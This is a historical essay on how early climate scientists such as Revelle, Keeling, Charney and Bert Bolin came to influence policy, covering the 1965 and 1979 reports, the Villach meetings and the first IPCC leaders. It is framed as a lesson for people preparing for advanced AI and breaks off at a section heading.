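# How early climate scientists came to shape policy, and what their careers suggest for people preparing for advanced AI

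## Who studied climate change before it became a political issue?

Between the late 1950s and the mid-1980s, a few dozen scientists studied whether carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas would warm the Earth. Governments paid for much of the research and occasionally asked what it meant, but they did not try to limit emissions. Climate change became a political issue between 1985 and 1988. Some of these scientists then helped found and lead the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Others testified to the US Congress, advised governments or campaigned, and many stayed in research. Their careers interest people preparing for advanced AI, who also hope that knowledge gathered early will influence governments' main decisions.

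### The basic science

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide is nearly transparent to visible light but absorbs infrared strongly and sends some of it back down, so adding the gas to the air warms the surface. This is the greenhouse effect. Carbon dioxide is a trace gas, meaning it makes up a tiny part of the air. Other trace gases also trap heat, including methane and the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

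In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the idea that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the Earth. In the 1930s Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, argued that the warming had already begun. Few scientists paid attention to either man, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Discovery of Global Warming* (2026), an online history of the field. Better calculations and measurements changed this in the 1950s. From 1958 Charles David Keeling, a young chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, measured carbon dioxide in clean air on the Hawaiian mountain Mauna Loa, and within a couple of years he showed that the level was rising.

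Scientists estimate the effect on temperature with a climate model, a set of physical equations that a computer solves step by step. The simplest models calculate how heat moves up and down a single column of air. General circulation models divide the globe into a grid, whose squares were hundreds of kilometres across in the 1970s, and calculate winds, rain, snow and temperature for each square. In a standard test, modellers double the carbon dioxide, let the simulated climate settle and note how much warmer it has become. That eventual warming, in degrees, is the climate sensitivity.

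Most officials see such numbers in a scientific assessment, a review of existing research that experts write to inform decisions. These experts judge how much trust each result deserves, usually without running new experiments.

### When the issue became political

Political scientists say an issue is "on the agenda" when officials, legislators and the media pay it serious attention, which takes more than one memo or hearing. In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and asked governments to consider agreements to restrict greenhouse gases. Policymakers ignored them, according to the American Institute of Physics. By the end of 1988, NASA climate modeller James Hansen had made headlines by testifying to Congress during a record hot summer, and governments had created the IPCC.

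Three international organisations were involved in studying climate change well before it became a political issue. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency for weather and climate. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba led in the 1980s, handles environmental problems. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) was a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. In February 1978, WMO, UNEP and ICSU's environment committee sponsored a workshop at IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, on what the carbon dioxide problem implied for energy strategy. The speakers included Bert Bolin, a Stockholm meteorologist, and George Woodwell, an American ecologist.

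### A small field with many homes

The label "climate scientist" mostly came later. The American Institute of Physics applies it to meteorologists, oceanographers, physicists and atmospheric chemists who might have identified themselves by their own discipline. According to the institute's history, a handful of people who had taken a year or so off from other work opened up the field. Around 1980, staff at IIASA remarked that an international conference on global warming twenty years earlier could have met "around a coffee table".

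Early climate scientists worked in weather services, government laboratories and universities. Joseph Smagorinsky and Syukuro Manabe built models at the US Weather Bureau, and Manabe's group later worked at a federal laboratory in Princeton. Hansen was at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. After the Second World War, Americans also did relevant work at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, the Air Force and the Ford Motor Company, according to *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act* (Oreskes and colleagues, 2023).

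Much of the early money came from the military, which wanted to understand weather and geophysics for future battles. In the Cold War, scientific progress also brought prestige. Carbon dioxide research was funded as a by-product of these aims, so its funding was irregular. In 1980 the editor of the *CO2 Newsletter*, a small American bulletin, complained that support was thin and had at one point interrupted even Keeling's measurements. Some researchers in government laboratories had to lobby their own sponsors. In March 1975 Michael MacCracken, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote to a colleague that scientists at the federal energy research agency were paying too little attention to carbon dioxide. A few years later the agency's successor, the Department of Energy, had a carbon dioxide research programme with a written plan for a national and international effort.

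The field was so small that the same people kept turning up. Keeling and the oceanographer Roger Revelle, his director at Scripps in the 1950s, wrote for the White House in 1965 and 1979. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist, sat on the president's science committee in 1965 and contributed to two reports on carbon dioxide in 1979.

### What the scientists told governments, 1956–1979

Revelle was the most senior of the early researchers and the first to speculate in public about harm. In May 1956 *Time* magazine quoted him on the possibility of "a violent effect on the earth's climate" in the following century. The next year he told a congressional committee that the greenhouse effect might one day turn Southern California and Texas into real deserts, and that the Arctic Ocean might lose its ice. *Climate change impacts* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that listeners took this more as science fiction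 than as prediction. Their reaction was reasonable given what anyone could calculate at the time.

Revelle chaired the group of five that wrote an appendix on carbon dioxide for *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report to Lyndon Johnson from the President's Science Advisory Committee. The other members were Keeling, Smagorinsky and two geochemists, Wallace Broecker of Columbia University and Harmon Craig of the University of California. By then, some fifteen thousand measurements at Mauna Loa and the South Pole had shown that carbon dioxide in the air rose by 1.36 percent between 1958 and 1963. The group compared this rise with fuel statistics and calculated that about half of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels was staying in the air. Many scientists had assumed that the ocean would take up most of it.

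They expected the air to contain about 25 percent more carbon dioxide by 2000 than in the nineteenth century. They used the best published calculation to estimate that this increase would cause 0.6 to 4 °C of warming, depending on how water vapour behaved, but warned that the calculation was probably too high. They called burning fossil fuels "a vast geophysical experiment" and said its results could harm people. They also thought useful predictions might be two or three years away, which was too hopeful.

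The only remedies they raised were deliberate changes to the climate in the opposite direction, and their conclusions did not propose burning less coal or oil. Spreading small reflecting particles over large areas of ocean might change the Earth's reflectivity by 1 percent for about $500 million a year. The group also wanted research into seeding the upper air to form cirrus clouds, which might alter atmospheric circulation in ways that offset the effects of the added gas. Physics Today's *climate science 50 years later* treats the appendix as the first official warning from scientists to policymakers. That seems fair, though the appendix was only 23 pages in a volume that also dealt with sewers, pest control and solid waste. A year later, a National Academy of Sciences panel cautioned against "dire predictions of drastic climatic changes" and expected nothing extraordinary until well into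 the twenty-first century.

Warnings kept reaching the White House. In July 1970 John Whitaker, an aide to Richard Nixon, received a paper on human effects on climate from the new Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president. Oreskes and colleagues report that he found the problem "particularly hairy". In July 1977 Frank Press, a geophysicist and Jimmy Carter's science adviser, sent Carter a one-page memo about carbon dioxide and the risk of catastrophic climate change. The energy secretary, James Schlesinger, thought the matter too uncertain for presidential action, according to a *Guardian* article republished on the news site Portside.

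Scientists themselves had supplied much of the uncertainty that gave the government a respectable reason to wait. But in the same year, an Academy panel explained why waiting might fail. *Overview and Recommendations*, which opens the National Academies' report *Energy and Climate*, pointed out that the effects of a century of fossil fuel use would take about a thousand years to fade. A government that waited until people could feel the change would therefore act too late. The panel added that the growth in fossil fuel use might have to be reversed if further research confirmed the risk. Carter signed the National Climate Program Act in 1978. His *Memorandum for the Heads of Departments and Agencies*, archived by the American Presidency Project, described the act's purpose as a better understanding of natural and man-made climatic change, and gave the Department of Commerce much of the work.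 The government therefore responded with more research, which most scientific panels had also asked for.

In July 1979 Woodwell, MacDonald, Revelle and Keeling sent the Council on Environmental Quality a short report in which they expected noticeable warming within decades and urged early changes in the management of fossil fuels and forests. Carter was then promoting synthetic fuels, liquid and gas fuels made largely from coal, to reduce American dependence on imported oil. On 30 July, with a decision on the programme before Congress, scientists at a Senate symposium urged the government to slow it because of the carbon dioxide it would release, as the climate history site All Our Yesterdays records in *scientists warn US Senators about synfuels and carbon dioxide build-up* (2022). Gus Speth, a member of the council who became its chair, took up the subject and summarised his staff's study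 in *Global Energy Futures and the Carbon Dioxide Problem*. Press, the science adviser, objected to the council's work in April 1980.

### The Charney report

Press had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent check on the science. The Academy chose nine scientists under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and deliberately looked outside its own Climate Research Board for people without a fixed view. Bolin was one of the nine. They met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July 1979 to identify the premises behind current understanding, judge how uncertain those premises were and summarise the result for policymakers.

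Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, first estimated the climate sensitivity with simple physics. The warming is

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

where ΔQ is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide and λ is the extra heat that the Earth loses for each degree it warms. ΔQ is about 4 watts per square metre. If nothing but temperature changes, λ is also about 4, and the Earth warms by 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and this roughly halves λ and doubles the warming to 2 °C. Snow and ice melt as well, which darkens the surface so that it absorbs more sunlight. With that included the group put λ at 1.7, give or take 0.8, and the warming at 1.6 to 4.5 °C, with 2.4 °C a likely value.

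Charney's group relied more on general circulation models. They had five sets of results, three from Manabe's group and two from Hansen's, with average warmings between about 2 and 3.9 °C. After comparing how the models handled clouds, snow and ice, they decided that Manabe's runs probably gave too little warming and Hansen's too much. They took 2 °C from Manabe as the lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's runs as the upper. They then allowed another 0.5 °C for error at the bottom and 1 °C at the top, where high clouds were the main worry, and arrived at a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C most probable.

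The range rested on less evidence than its later fame might suggest. Only one of the five sets of results had been published, and the group described its bounds as "at best informed guesses". Yet modellers were still finding roughly the same numbers decades later. The group also suspected that the oceans would absorb heat and delay visible warming by decades. Given this possible delay, Verner Suomi, who chaired the Climate Research Board, warned in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

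At the start of 1980, the editor of the *CO2 Newsletter* was optimistic that political institutions were beginning to give climate change the attention it deserved, but that attention was still several years away. The next large Academy report, in 1983, did not put the issue on the political agenda either.

### Four roles and three assets

By 1980 scientists had already tried most of the ways in which they would later influence climate policy. Four roles cover nearly all of them:

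- An assessor reviews the research, usually on a panel, and reports what it supports. Charney's group did this, and kept to it strictly: its members said they were not competent to project how human society would develop.
- A witness gives evidence in person to legislators, as Revelle did in 1957.
- An official or adviser holds a government post or counsels those who do. Press and Speth both worked this way, and they disagreed.
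- An advocate presses for a particular decision, from inside a campaign group or without one. Woodwell and his three co-authors were acting as advocates in July 1979.

One person can play several parts. Revelle was a witness in 1957, an assessor in 1965 and an advocate in 1979.

Scientists also bring different strengths to these roles. Subject expertise is knowledge of the climate problem, such as Keeling's knowledge of carbon dioxide in the air. Organising experience is practice in running research programmes, committees and assessments. Standing is the reputation, office and contacts that make officials listen. Press's standing allowed him to put a page about carbon dioxide in front of a president.

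These assets do not always come together. In April 1979 MacDonald chaired a study for the Department of Energy by JASON, a group of eminent scientists, many of them physicists, who advised the government mostly on defence. *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979) estimated the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide. The scientists had plenty of standing, but when Charney and colleagues checked their figure that summer, they found it 1.5 to 2 times too large.

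## What had the first leaders of the IPCC done before 1988?

When Bert Bolin became the first chairman of the IPCC in November 1988, he had studied carbon dioxide for about thirty years. He had also run an institute, a journal and several international research programmes, and he was advising the Swedish government. For most of his career nobody asked him for a climate policy, and he gained much of his organising experience and standing through work on weather forecasts, satellites and acid rain.

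The new panel divided its work among three groups, on climate science, the effects of climate change and possible responses. Their chairs, John Houghton, Yuri Izrael and Fred Bernthal, owed their posts more directly to their governments.

### Weather forecasting and the carbon cycle

Bolin grew up in Nyköping, south of Stockholm. According to Rodhe (2013) in *Bert Bolin (1925–2007)*, his father, a teacher with a passion for weather, took him in 1942 to ask the deputy director of Sweden's weather service about his prospects. During military service in Stockholm in 1947, Bolin met Carl-Gustaf Rossby, one of the world's leading meteorologists, who had just come home after two decades in the United States. Bolin became Rossby's student and got to know his contacts.

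In 1950 Bolin went to Chicago and Princeton for a year. At Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann were trying to forecast the weather by computer. They started from measured pressures and winds, used the equations of motion to calculate the state of the air a short time later, and repeated the step until they had a forecast for the next day. The institute's computer was not ready, so the team travelled to an army base in Maryland to use ENIAC, an early electronic computer (Sörlin and Paglia, *Stockholm*, 2024). General circulation models of the climate grew out of the same method. Bolin also met the modeller Joseph Smagorinsky during the year.

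Back in Stockholm, Bolin worked as a link between the Swedish Air Force and Rossby's department. In the autumn of 1953, military couriers carried weather maps to a new Swedish computer. It calculated through the night, and the couriers took the results back to the Air Force in the morning. Rodhe dates the world's first operational computer forecasts to Rossby's group in 1954. The work taught Bolin to deal with officials who needed an answer by a fixed time, although they wanted to know about the next two days rather than the next century.

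Bolin finished his doctorate in 1956, and Rossby advised him to broaden his interests to the chemistry of the air and the cycles that carry carbon and other elements between air, sea and living things. Rossby, who had become curious about pollution and carbon dioxide, led Swedish planning for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research campaign in 1957 and 1958, and made sure that it included carbon dioxide measurements. Bolin was secretary of the Swedish committee. This change of subject contributed more than any other step to Bolin's expertise in climate, and he made it because his supervisor found the problem interesting.

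Rossby died of a heart attack in August 1957. Bolin, who was 32 and had finished his doctorate only a year earlier, took over both the institute and the Swedish committee. He became professor of meteorology in 1961 and held the chair for almost thirty years. From 1958 to 1983 he was also editor-in-chief of *Tellus*, the journal that Rossby had founded and in which Revelle and Keeling published. The Swedish government paid for leading foreign scientists to visit the institute, and Keeling spent a year there in 1961–62.

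Bolin might have earned this standing eventually, but he inherited much of it early because Rossby died. He also inherited Rossby's unusual patrons. Sörlin and Paglia emphasise that Rossby had relied on Sweden's prime minister, its Air Force and American military money. A gifted young meteorologist elsewhere would have had far fewer visitors and much less to organise.

### The 1959 forecast

In 1959 Bolin and a Stockholm colleague, Erik Eriksson, published an estimate of how much carbon dioxide the air would contain by 2000 if nobody controlled emissions. To make it, they had to work out how much of the gas the ocean would take up.

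One clue was carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. The carbon-14 in coal and oil decayed long ago, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and wood from different decades preserves a record of the dilution. Because the dilution was small, other scientists had concluded that the ocean must have absorbed most of the added carbon dioxide. But carbon atoms constantly move between air and sea in both directions, which can keep the dilution small even while the total carbon dioxide in the air rises. Bolin and Eriksson showed that the evidence from wood was compatible with a quarter to a half of the added gas staying in the air, as Bolin and Bischof explained in *Variations of the carbon dioxide content of the atmosphere in the northern hemisphere* (1970).

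Measurements soon supported them. Keeling in 1960, and Bolin and Keeling in 1963, found that nearly half of the gas was staying in the air. Revelle's group reported a similar share to Johnson in 1965.

Bolin presented the forecast to the National Academy of Sciences in Washington in April 1959, when he was 33. *Bert Bolin and his 1959 forecast of atmospheric carbon dioxide* (Somerville, 2009) says the *New York Times* reported that within 40 years carbon dioxide might be 25 to 30 percent above its level when people began using fuels. Science News' *Science Past from the issue of May 9, 1959* gives the rise as 25 percent over the 150 years to 2000. Bolin also told the meeting that carbon dioxide had probably risen by about 8 percent over the previous century, rather than the usually quoted 2 percent.

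The air at Mauna Loa contained about 370 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000, compared with about 280 before industrialisation. This rise of about 32 percent was slightly more than the top of Bolin's range. Somerville calls the forecast "remarkably accurate", which is fair, especially since Keeling had barely begun measuring when Bolin made it.

Bolin's later forecasts, made with better data, were worse. In 1970 he and Walter Bischof used official projections of fuel use to forecast 370 to 395 parts per million at the end of the century, up from 320 in 1968, in an abstract that All Our Yesterdays reproduces. A little later the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer cited an estimate by Bolin of about 400, in a passage that Common Dreams (2014) quotes. That would have been a rise of 80 parts per million from the 1968 level, but the actual rise was about 50. Bolin understood the ocean well,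 but a forecast for 2000 also depended on how much fuel people would burn, which a meteorologist had no special knowledge of, so his success in 1959 probably owed something to luck.

The forecast established Bolin as an expert on the carbon cycle, and through it he met the leading scientists in Washington. It was a warning about temperature, made when no government was considering limits on fuel use.

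### Satellites and the Global Atmospheric Research Programme

In the 1960s Bolin spent much of his time organising other people's research. He had already led the launch of Sweden's first rocket, according to Stockholm University's *Bert Bolin*. From 1965 to 1967 he was scientific director of the European Space Research Organisation in Paris, which was run jointly by several governments. He coordinated scientists' requests for the first European satellites and helped plan a permanent rocket range at Kiruna in the far north of Sweden. This work gave him practice in getting scientists from several countries to agree on expensive shared equipment, though none of it concerned climate policy.

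Satellites also made possible the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, the project that did most to prepare Bolin for the IPCC. For the first time, meteorologists could hope to observe the whole atmosphere at once, and in 1962 Charney proposed the international effort that became the programme. ICSU created a committee on atmospheric sciences in 1964 and made Bolin its first chairman. In the summer of 1967 he gathered about seventy scientists at a trade union training centre outside Stockholm for two weeks of planning.

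They had intended to run an experiment for one or two years, with helium balloons taking measurements around the world. At the conference they decided instead on a long-term programme with a series of global experiments. WMO and ICSU then set up a joint organising committee and appointed Bolin its chairman. *The Swedish UN Initiative*, another chapter of Sörlin and Paglia's book, attributes his selection to his scientific record and perhaps even more to his integrity, his communication skills and his ability to inspire people.

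The chairmanship gave him experience that few climate researchers had. WMO belonged to governments and ICSU to scientists, so he had to satisfy both. He also had to keep the work going during the Cold War, when a global observing system was of little use without data from both blocs.

Rodhe traces the programme to scientists who were excited by the success of computer forecasting and wanted to use satellites to improve it. The Irish Times' obituary of Bolin, *Scientist who persuaded the world to take climate change seriously*, presents the programme partly as a response to his warning about carbon dioxide. Rodhe's account is more convincing, because in 1967 only a small network of specialists worried about climate change.

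Climate became a larger part of the programme in the 1970s. In 1974 Bolin organised and chaired a two-week conference near Stockholm on the physical basis of climate and on climate models. Rodhe calls it the first major attempt to plan global climate research. The conference led towards the World Climate Research Programme, which replaced the earlier programme in 1980. By then Bolin and his colleagues were planning how to study climate change but not yet how to limit it.

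The programme trained other people besides Bolin. Charney and Verner Suomi helped to develop it before they worked on the Academy's 1979 report on carbon dioxide. Bo Döös, who ran the Stockholm institute while Bolin was in Paris, later directed the World Climate Programme. In 1987, when American officials were discussing how governments might assess climate change, Döös helped to draft a proposal for an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change". According to Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, he modelled it on an intergovernmental panel that had overseen the research programme's first global experiment, part of its work to improve weather forecasts. Many officials helped to shape the final design, and Agrawala says that much of the process remains obscure.

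### Acid rain

Bolin's first major scientific assessment for an international political meeting, prepared in the early 1970s, was about acid rain. The sulphur in coal and oil burns to form a gas that makes rain acidic and that winds can carry across borders. Eriksson and his colleagues had collected rain samples for years. Svante Odén, a soil scientist who visited Bolin's institute in the early 1960s, noticed from their data that rain was becoming more acidic. In October 1967 he published the findings in Sweden's largest daily newspaper, and acid rain very quickly became a national issue.

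Sweden was about to propose the United Nations conference on the environment that took place in Stockholm in 1972. Each step of the preparations gave scientists a chance to influence policy. Bolin played a leading part and chose acid rain as the subject of Sweden's own case study for the conference, because he wanted to draw political attention to a kind of pollution that no country could stop alone. He knew as much about carbon dioxide as anyone in Sweden, but acid rain was already damaging Swedish lakes, and much of the sulphur came from other countries. The Swedish government could therefore support the study without first accepting most of the blame.

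Bolin's group traced the sulphur from its sources to its effects on lakes and life on land. Rodhe, a member of the group, calls the result the first comprehensive assessment of the problem. The idea was new and many people doubted it, but Rodhe says Bolin's "factual and passionate defence" did much to win over the critics.

This experience was closer to the IPCC's work than anything Bolin had done before. He had to combine several sciences, write for governments and defend the result before people with reasons to reject it. The study also had a political purpose from the start. In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. Bolin was thus seriously involved in environmental policy more than a decade before governments took up climate change.

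### From the carbon cycle to the prime minister's office

Bolin continued his research while serving on committees. He worked with ICSU's Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) and edited four of its major reports, long reviews in which specialists pooled what they knew. *The Global Carbon Cycle* (1979) drew together work on the air, oceans, soils and plants, and kept Bolin in touch with biologists as well as physicists.

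In 1983, with encouragement from Mostafa Tolba of UNEP, Bolin began a project on the links between climate and ecosystems. It produced SCOPE's 29th report, the scientific basis for the 1985 Villach conference. Tolba, at least, now clearly had climate policy in mind, and he wanted governments to negotiate. The project also helped Bolin's later candidacy to lead the IPCC, although he could not have known it would. By 1985 he had worked closely with all three organisations that sponsored Villach, two of which, WMO and UNEP, later created the IPCC.

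In 1985 and 1986 he chaired another ICSU group, which planned a large research programme on how the planet's physical and living systems affect one another. Agrawala describes him as a veteran of almost every international climate assessment since 1970.

Bolin's standing in Sweden was rising too. He sat on the government's scientific advisory board from 1983 to 1986 and then advised the prime minister on science policy until 1988. Rajendra Pachauri, who later chaired the IPCC, wrote in a tribute that Bolin advised the deputy prime minister from 1988 to 1991. If Pachauri has the dates right, Bolin worked for a national government during his first three years as IPCC chairman. In 1988 he also won the Tyler Prize, a major American award for environmental science. The Tyler Prize's *Bert R.J. Bolin* credits him and "a handful of other scientists" with the existence of several international programmes.

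### Why Bolin?

Marc Hudson, a writer on climate politics, says in *Book Review* (2014) that the IPCC needed someone reliable and that Bolin was the logical choice. He describes Bolin as cautious and slow to use apocalyptic language. That caution would have mattered to governments that disagreed about whether to act.

Rodhe explains Bolin's influence by five qualities:

- a solid scientific career, which made other scientists respect him
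- broad knowledge, which extended from the atmosphere and oceans to biogeochemistry and social science
- an ability to see the big picture and to summarise
- diplomatic talent
- involvement in the community and a wish to see research put to practical use.

Rodhe, who wrote the list, admired Bolin. Bolin had supervised his doctorate, they had worked together on acid rain, and in December 2007 Bolin watched the IPCC's Nobel ceremony on television in Rodhe's flat. Someone writing an affectionate memoir is also likely to attribute success to character. The list leaves out Rossby's early death, the institute that came with contacts and money, and Sweden's interest in sponsoring environmental diplomacy. Rodhe mentions most of these in his narrative, and without them Bolin would have had fewer chances to show his qualities.

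But people less close to Bolin give similar accounts of his diplomacy. The historian Spencer Weart, quoted in Pearce's *Bert Bolin* (2008), says Bolin combined scientific understanding with an unusual ability to communicate and inspire. In Madrid in 1995, when Bolin was chairman of the IPCC, delegates argued late into the night over one sentence about whether humans were influencing the climate. Houghton presided over the meeting. According to NCSE, an American group that defends science teaching, Bolin hardly spoke in public but talked privately with every faction. The delegates eventually agreed on a "discernible human influence".

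Bolin's earlier work also shows in how he ran the first assessment, which the panel had to finish in about a year and a half. Some scientists feared that government delegates would make it political. In *Key issues during the first decade of IPCC Activities*, Bolin wrote that the panel's success depended on attracting the best scientists and on producing reports that other scientists would accept. The organisers therefore held many workshops and asked outside experts to criticise the drafts, so the work involved far more researchers than just the authors. Bolin also attended every session of the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention to keep delegates up to date on the science.

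Bolin mostly kept assessment apart from advocacy, but he was willing to advocate when he thought politicians were using small scientific disagreements as an excuse not to act. The convention committed countries to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, and Bolin insisted that politicians had to decide what was dangerous. But in 1991 he said that scientists knew enough for governments to act, and in 1997 he suggested 450 parts per million as a possible safe limit for carbon dioxide. Pearce reports that this undermined a widespread view that 550 was low enough.

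### Houghton, Izrael and Bernthal

Governments had agreed in advance which countries would provide the working group chairs, and Agrawala says their choice reflected both technical strength and political power. Britain chaired the group on climate science, the Soviet Union the group on effects, and the United States the group on responses.

Houghton was a physicist and the head of the UK Met Office. EBSCO's *United Nations Creates a Panel to Study Climate Change* describes Izrael, who led the Soviet weather service, as a physicist and mathematician. Agrawala calls both men WMO veterans, which is unsurprising because the head of a weather service usually represents the country at WMO. Both had scientific training and experience of running large organisations and negotiating with other governments. Their offices also made them obvious candidates once Britain and the Soviet Union had each been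 given a group, so it is hard to tell how much each man's record contributed to his selection and how much his job did.

Bernthal was a State Department official. The American choice is the most revealing of the three because Agrawala judges that the United States had more accumulated expertise in climate research and assessment than any other country. It was also the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, and its fossil fuel companies strongly opposed restrictions. The group on responses would discuss what governments might do about emissions, and the American government seems to have preferred someone who could speak for it over someone who had studied the climate.

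Bolin thought the procedures worked well for Houghton's group, whose report scientists broadly accepted. Izrael's group had more difficulties. Bernthal's group struggled because it had to handle technical information and political judgements about the future at the same time, and Bolin concluded that the panel should separate the two.

This is not a fair comparison of scientists and diplomats as chairs, because Houghton's group could draw on decades of measurements and models. Less was known about the effects of climate change, and the costs of possible responses were even more uncertain. Bolin criticised how the panel had defined the third group's task and did not blame Bernthal. Houghton's background probably helped him win scientists' trust, but he also had the subject on which they agreed most.

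### Robert Watson

Robert Watson succeeded Bolin as the IPCC's second chairman in 1997. He had done research on the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and had worked at NASA and the White House. Governments had already used scientific assessments to negotiate limits on the chemicals that destroyed ozone, so someone from that field knew how experts could inform a treaty. Bolin had learned something similar from acid rain.

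Watson thought an assessment should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In *Reflections on the IPCC*, he attributed much of the panel's early success to Bolin's integrity and willingness to listen. He also acknowledged that the assessment completed under his own leadership in 2001 had involved too few leading macroeconomists, development experts and people from private companies, and had treated questions of fairness superficially. The panel's subject had grown well beyond the physics and chemistry in which its first two chairmen had trained.

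Watson's term ended in 2002, when the panel elected Pachauri, according to *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, an archived encyclopedia article. Governments appoint the representatives who make up the panel. A scientist could become chairman through work on climate, acid rain or ozone, but needed the support of governments to keep the position.

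## Why did scientists call for policy in 1985 when they had not in 1980?

In November 1980, eight years before he became chairman of the IPCC, Bert Bolin chaired a meeting on carbon dioxide in Villach, Austria. The experts there told the sponsors, UNEP, WMO and ICSU, that the world needed more research. In October 1985 the same organisations brought scientists to Villach again. This time the scientists asked governments to take global warming into account in their policies and raised the possibility of a treaty.

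Several participants later attributed the change to new findings about methane and other trace gases. The findings mattered, but experts had published much of the case two years earlier, and estimates of how much the Earth would warm had hardly changed. By 1985 the sponsors were also asking for advice on policy, and governments had just agreed on a treaty about the ozone layer.

### The 1980 meeting

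International meetings of climate experts usually ended with a request for research. Before the first World Climate Conference, in Geneva in February 1979, the executive committee of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) asked the participants to consider whether ministers should meet to discuss climate. The participants mostly recommended more research instead. Their declaration, in the WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979), urged nations "to foresee and to prevent" harmful man-made changes in climate, but they did not ask for limits on emissions. All Our Yesterdays blames sceptical scientists, including John Mason, the head of the UK Met Office, for blocking a stronger statement.

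The meeting in Villach the next year was smaller and brought together several disciplines. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who attended, told the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, that this was when "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". Their joint statement was more restrained. They thought serious effects likely enough to justify an international research programme, but said it was too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide. Few people outside the field saw the statement. On the train home, Bolin and other participants agreed that they needed a bigger study.

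Individual scientists could already say more to their own governments than they were willing to say as a group. In 1975 the Swedish government asked Bolin to summarise what scientists knew about climate change. Bolin (2010) recalls in *Early international assessments of climate change* that a government energy bill later that year predicted that worries about climate, rather than shortages, would probably limit the burning of fossil fuels.

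International scientific bodies relied on cooperation between people from rival countries, so they were more careful to avoid statements that might seem partisan. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026) describes how journalists asked a leader of a study by SCOPE, ICSU's environment committee, what governments should do. He replied that they should read the report. When the journalists asked what should happen next, he told them to read it again.

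### SCOPE 29 and the 1985 conference

The bigger study became SCOPE 29, which Bolin edited with Bo Döös, the environmental scientist Jill Jäger and Richard Warrick. UNEP provided most of the money. The editors had a longer record of measurements than the experts of 1980, and carbon dioxide in the air had risen from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 343 in 1984. They concluded that doubled carbon dioxide would probably warm the Earth by 1.5 to 5.5 °C and that the sea might rise by 20 to 165 centimetres.

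Eighty-nine scientists from 29 countries and the three sponsoring organisations discussed the study in Villach from 9 to 15 October 1985. They spent only one day on scientific presentations and debate, and disagreed little.

James Bruce, a senior official in Canada's weather service, chaired the 1985 conference. The World Meteorological Organization's *Report of the International Conference* (1986) lists him as chairman, and he later discussed his part in the conference with the researcher Wendy Franz. The International Science Council names Bolin instead, probably because Bolin had chaired the 1980 meeting and led the work on SCOPE 29.

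The participants began their conclusions by noting that governments were planning dams, irrigation, coastal defences and energy supplies as if the future climate would resemble the past, and that this was "no longer a good assumption". They also linked climate change closely to acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. They said that some warming now seemed inevitable, but that policies on energy conservation, fossil fuels and greenhouse gases could profoundly affect how fast and how far it went.

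The scientists at the 1985 conference asked governments to use these findings when making policy. They also asked the sponsors to set up a task force, arrange regular assessments and, if necessary, start considering a global convention. They did not propose an emissions limit or a date for one. Tom Wigley, a senior climate scientist, later called the conference a "waffly non-event", according to All Our Yesterdays. The wording partly supports him, but their requests still went well beyond what the 1980 meeting had been willing to recommend.

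### How much had the findings changed?

Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the 1985 findings with those of earlier assessments. She looked at how much warming experts expected and when, how much of it they attributed to gases other than carbon dioxide, and what they recommended. The table shows her comparison for the two Villach meetings and SCOPE 29.

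| | Villach, 1980 | SCOPE 29 | Villach, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from a doubling | 1.5–4.5 °C | 1.5–5.5 °C | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| Date of doubling | Somewhat earlier than in SCOPE 29, for carbon dioxide alone | From about 2050 to after 2100 for carbon dioxide alone; possibly by about 2030 with other gases | Possibly by 2030 with other gases |
| Role of other gases | Not the main subject | Add about half as much warming as carbon dioxide | Already almost as important as carbon dioxide |
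| Recommended response | More research; a management plan is premature | Data on other gases are inadequate for deciding how to limit them | Use the findings in policy; consider a convention if necessary |

Jule Charney's group had already given the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979. SCOPE 29 raised the top of that range and projected that carbon dioxide would double somewhat later than the experts of 1980 had expected. Neither change made the case for policy clearly stronger. The conference then went back to the narrower range and lowered the top estimate of sea level rise to 140 centimetres.

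The participants were also more careful than SCOPE 29's editors about the warming that had already happened. They said it was consistent with the rise in greenhouse gases, but that nobody could yet rigorously attribute it to those gases. They therefore made bolder recommendations than earlier groups but slightly more cautious claims about the science. Franz concludes that the conference did not mark a change in scientific consensus, and she is clearly right about the expected warming.

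However, her comparison leaves out some of what the scientists had learned. The American Institute of Physics lists better computer models, a measured rise in global temperature and the discovery that carbon dioxide had fallen sharply during past ice ages. Such findings can strengthen the case for an estimate without changing it. Franz accepts that experts were reporting their results with increasing confidence. That confidence would have made a call for policy easier to defend, but it does not explain why scientists who had asked for research in 1980 were discussing a treaty five years later.

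### Did trace gases make the problem urgent?

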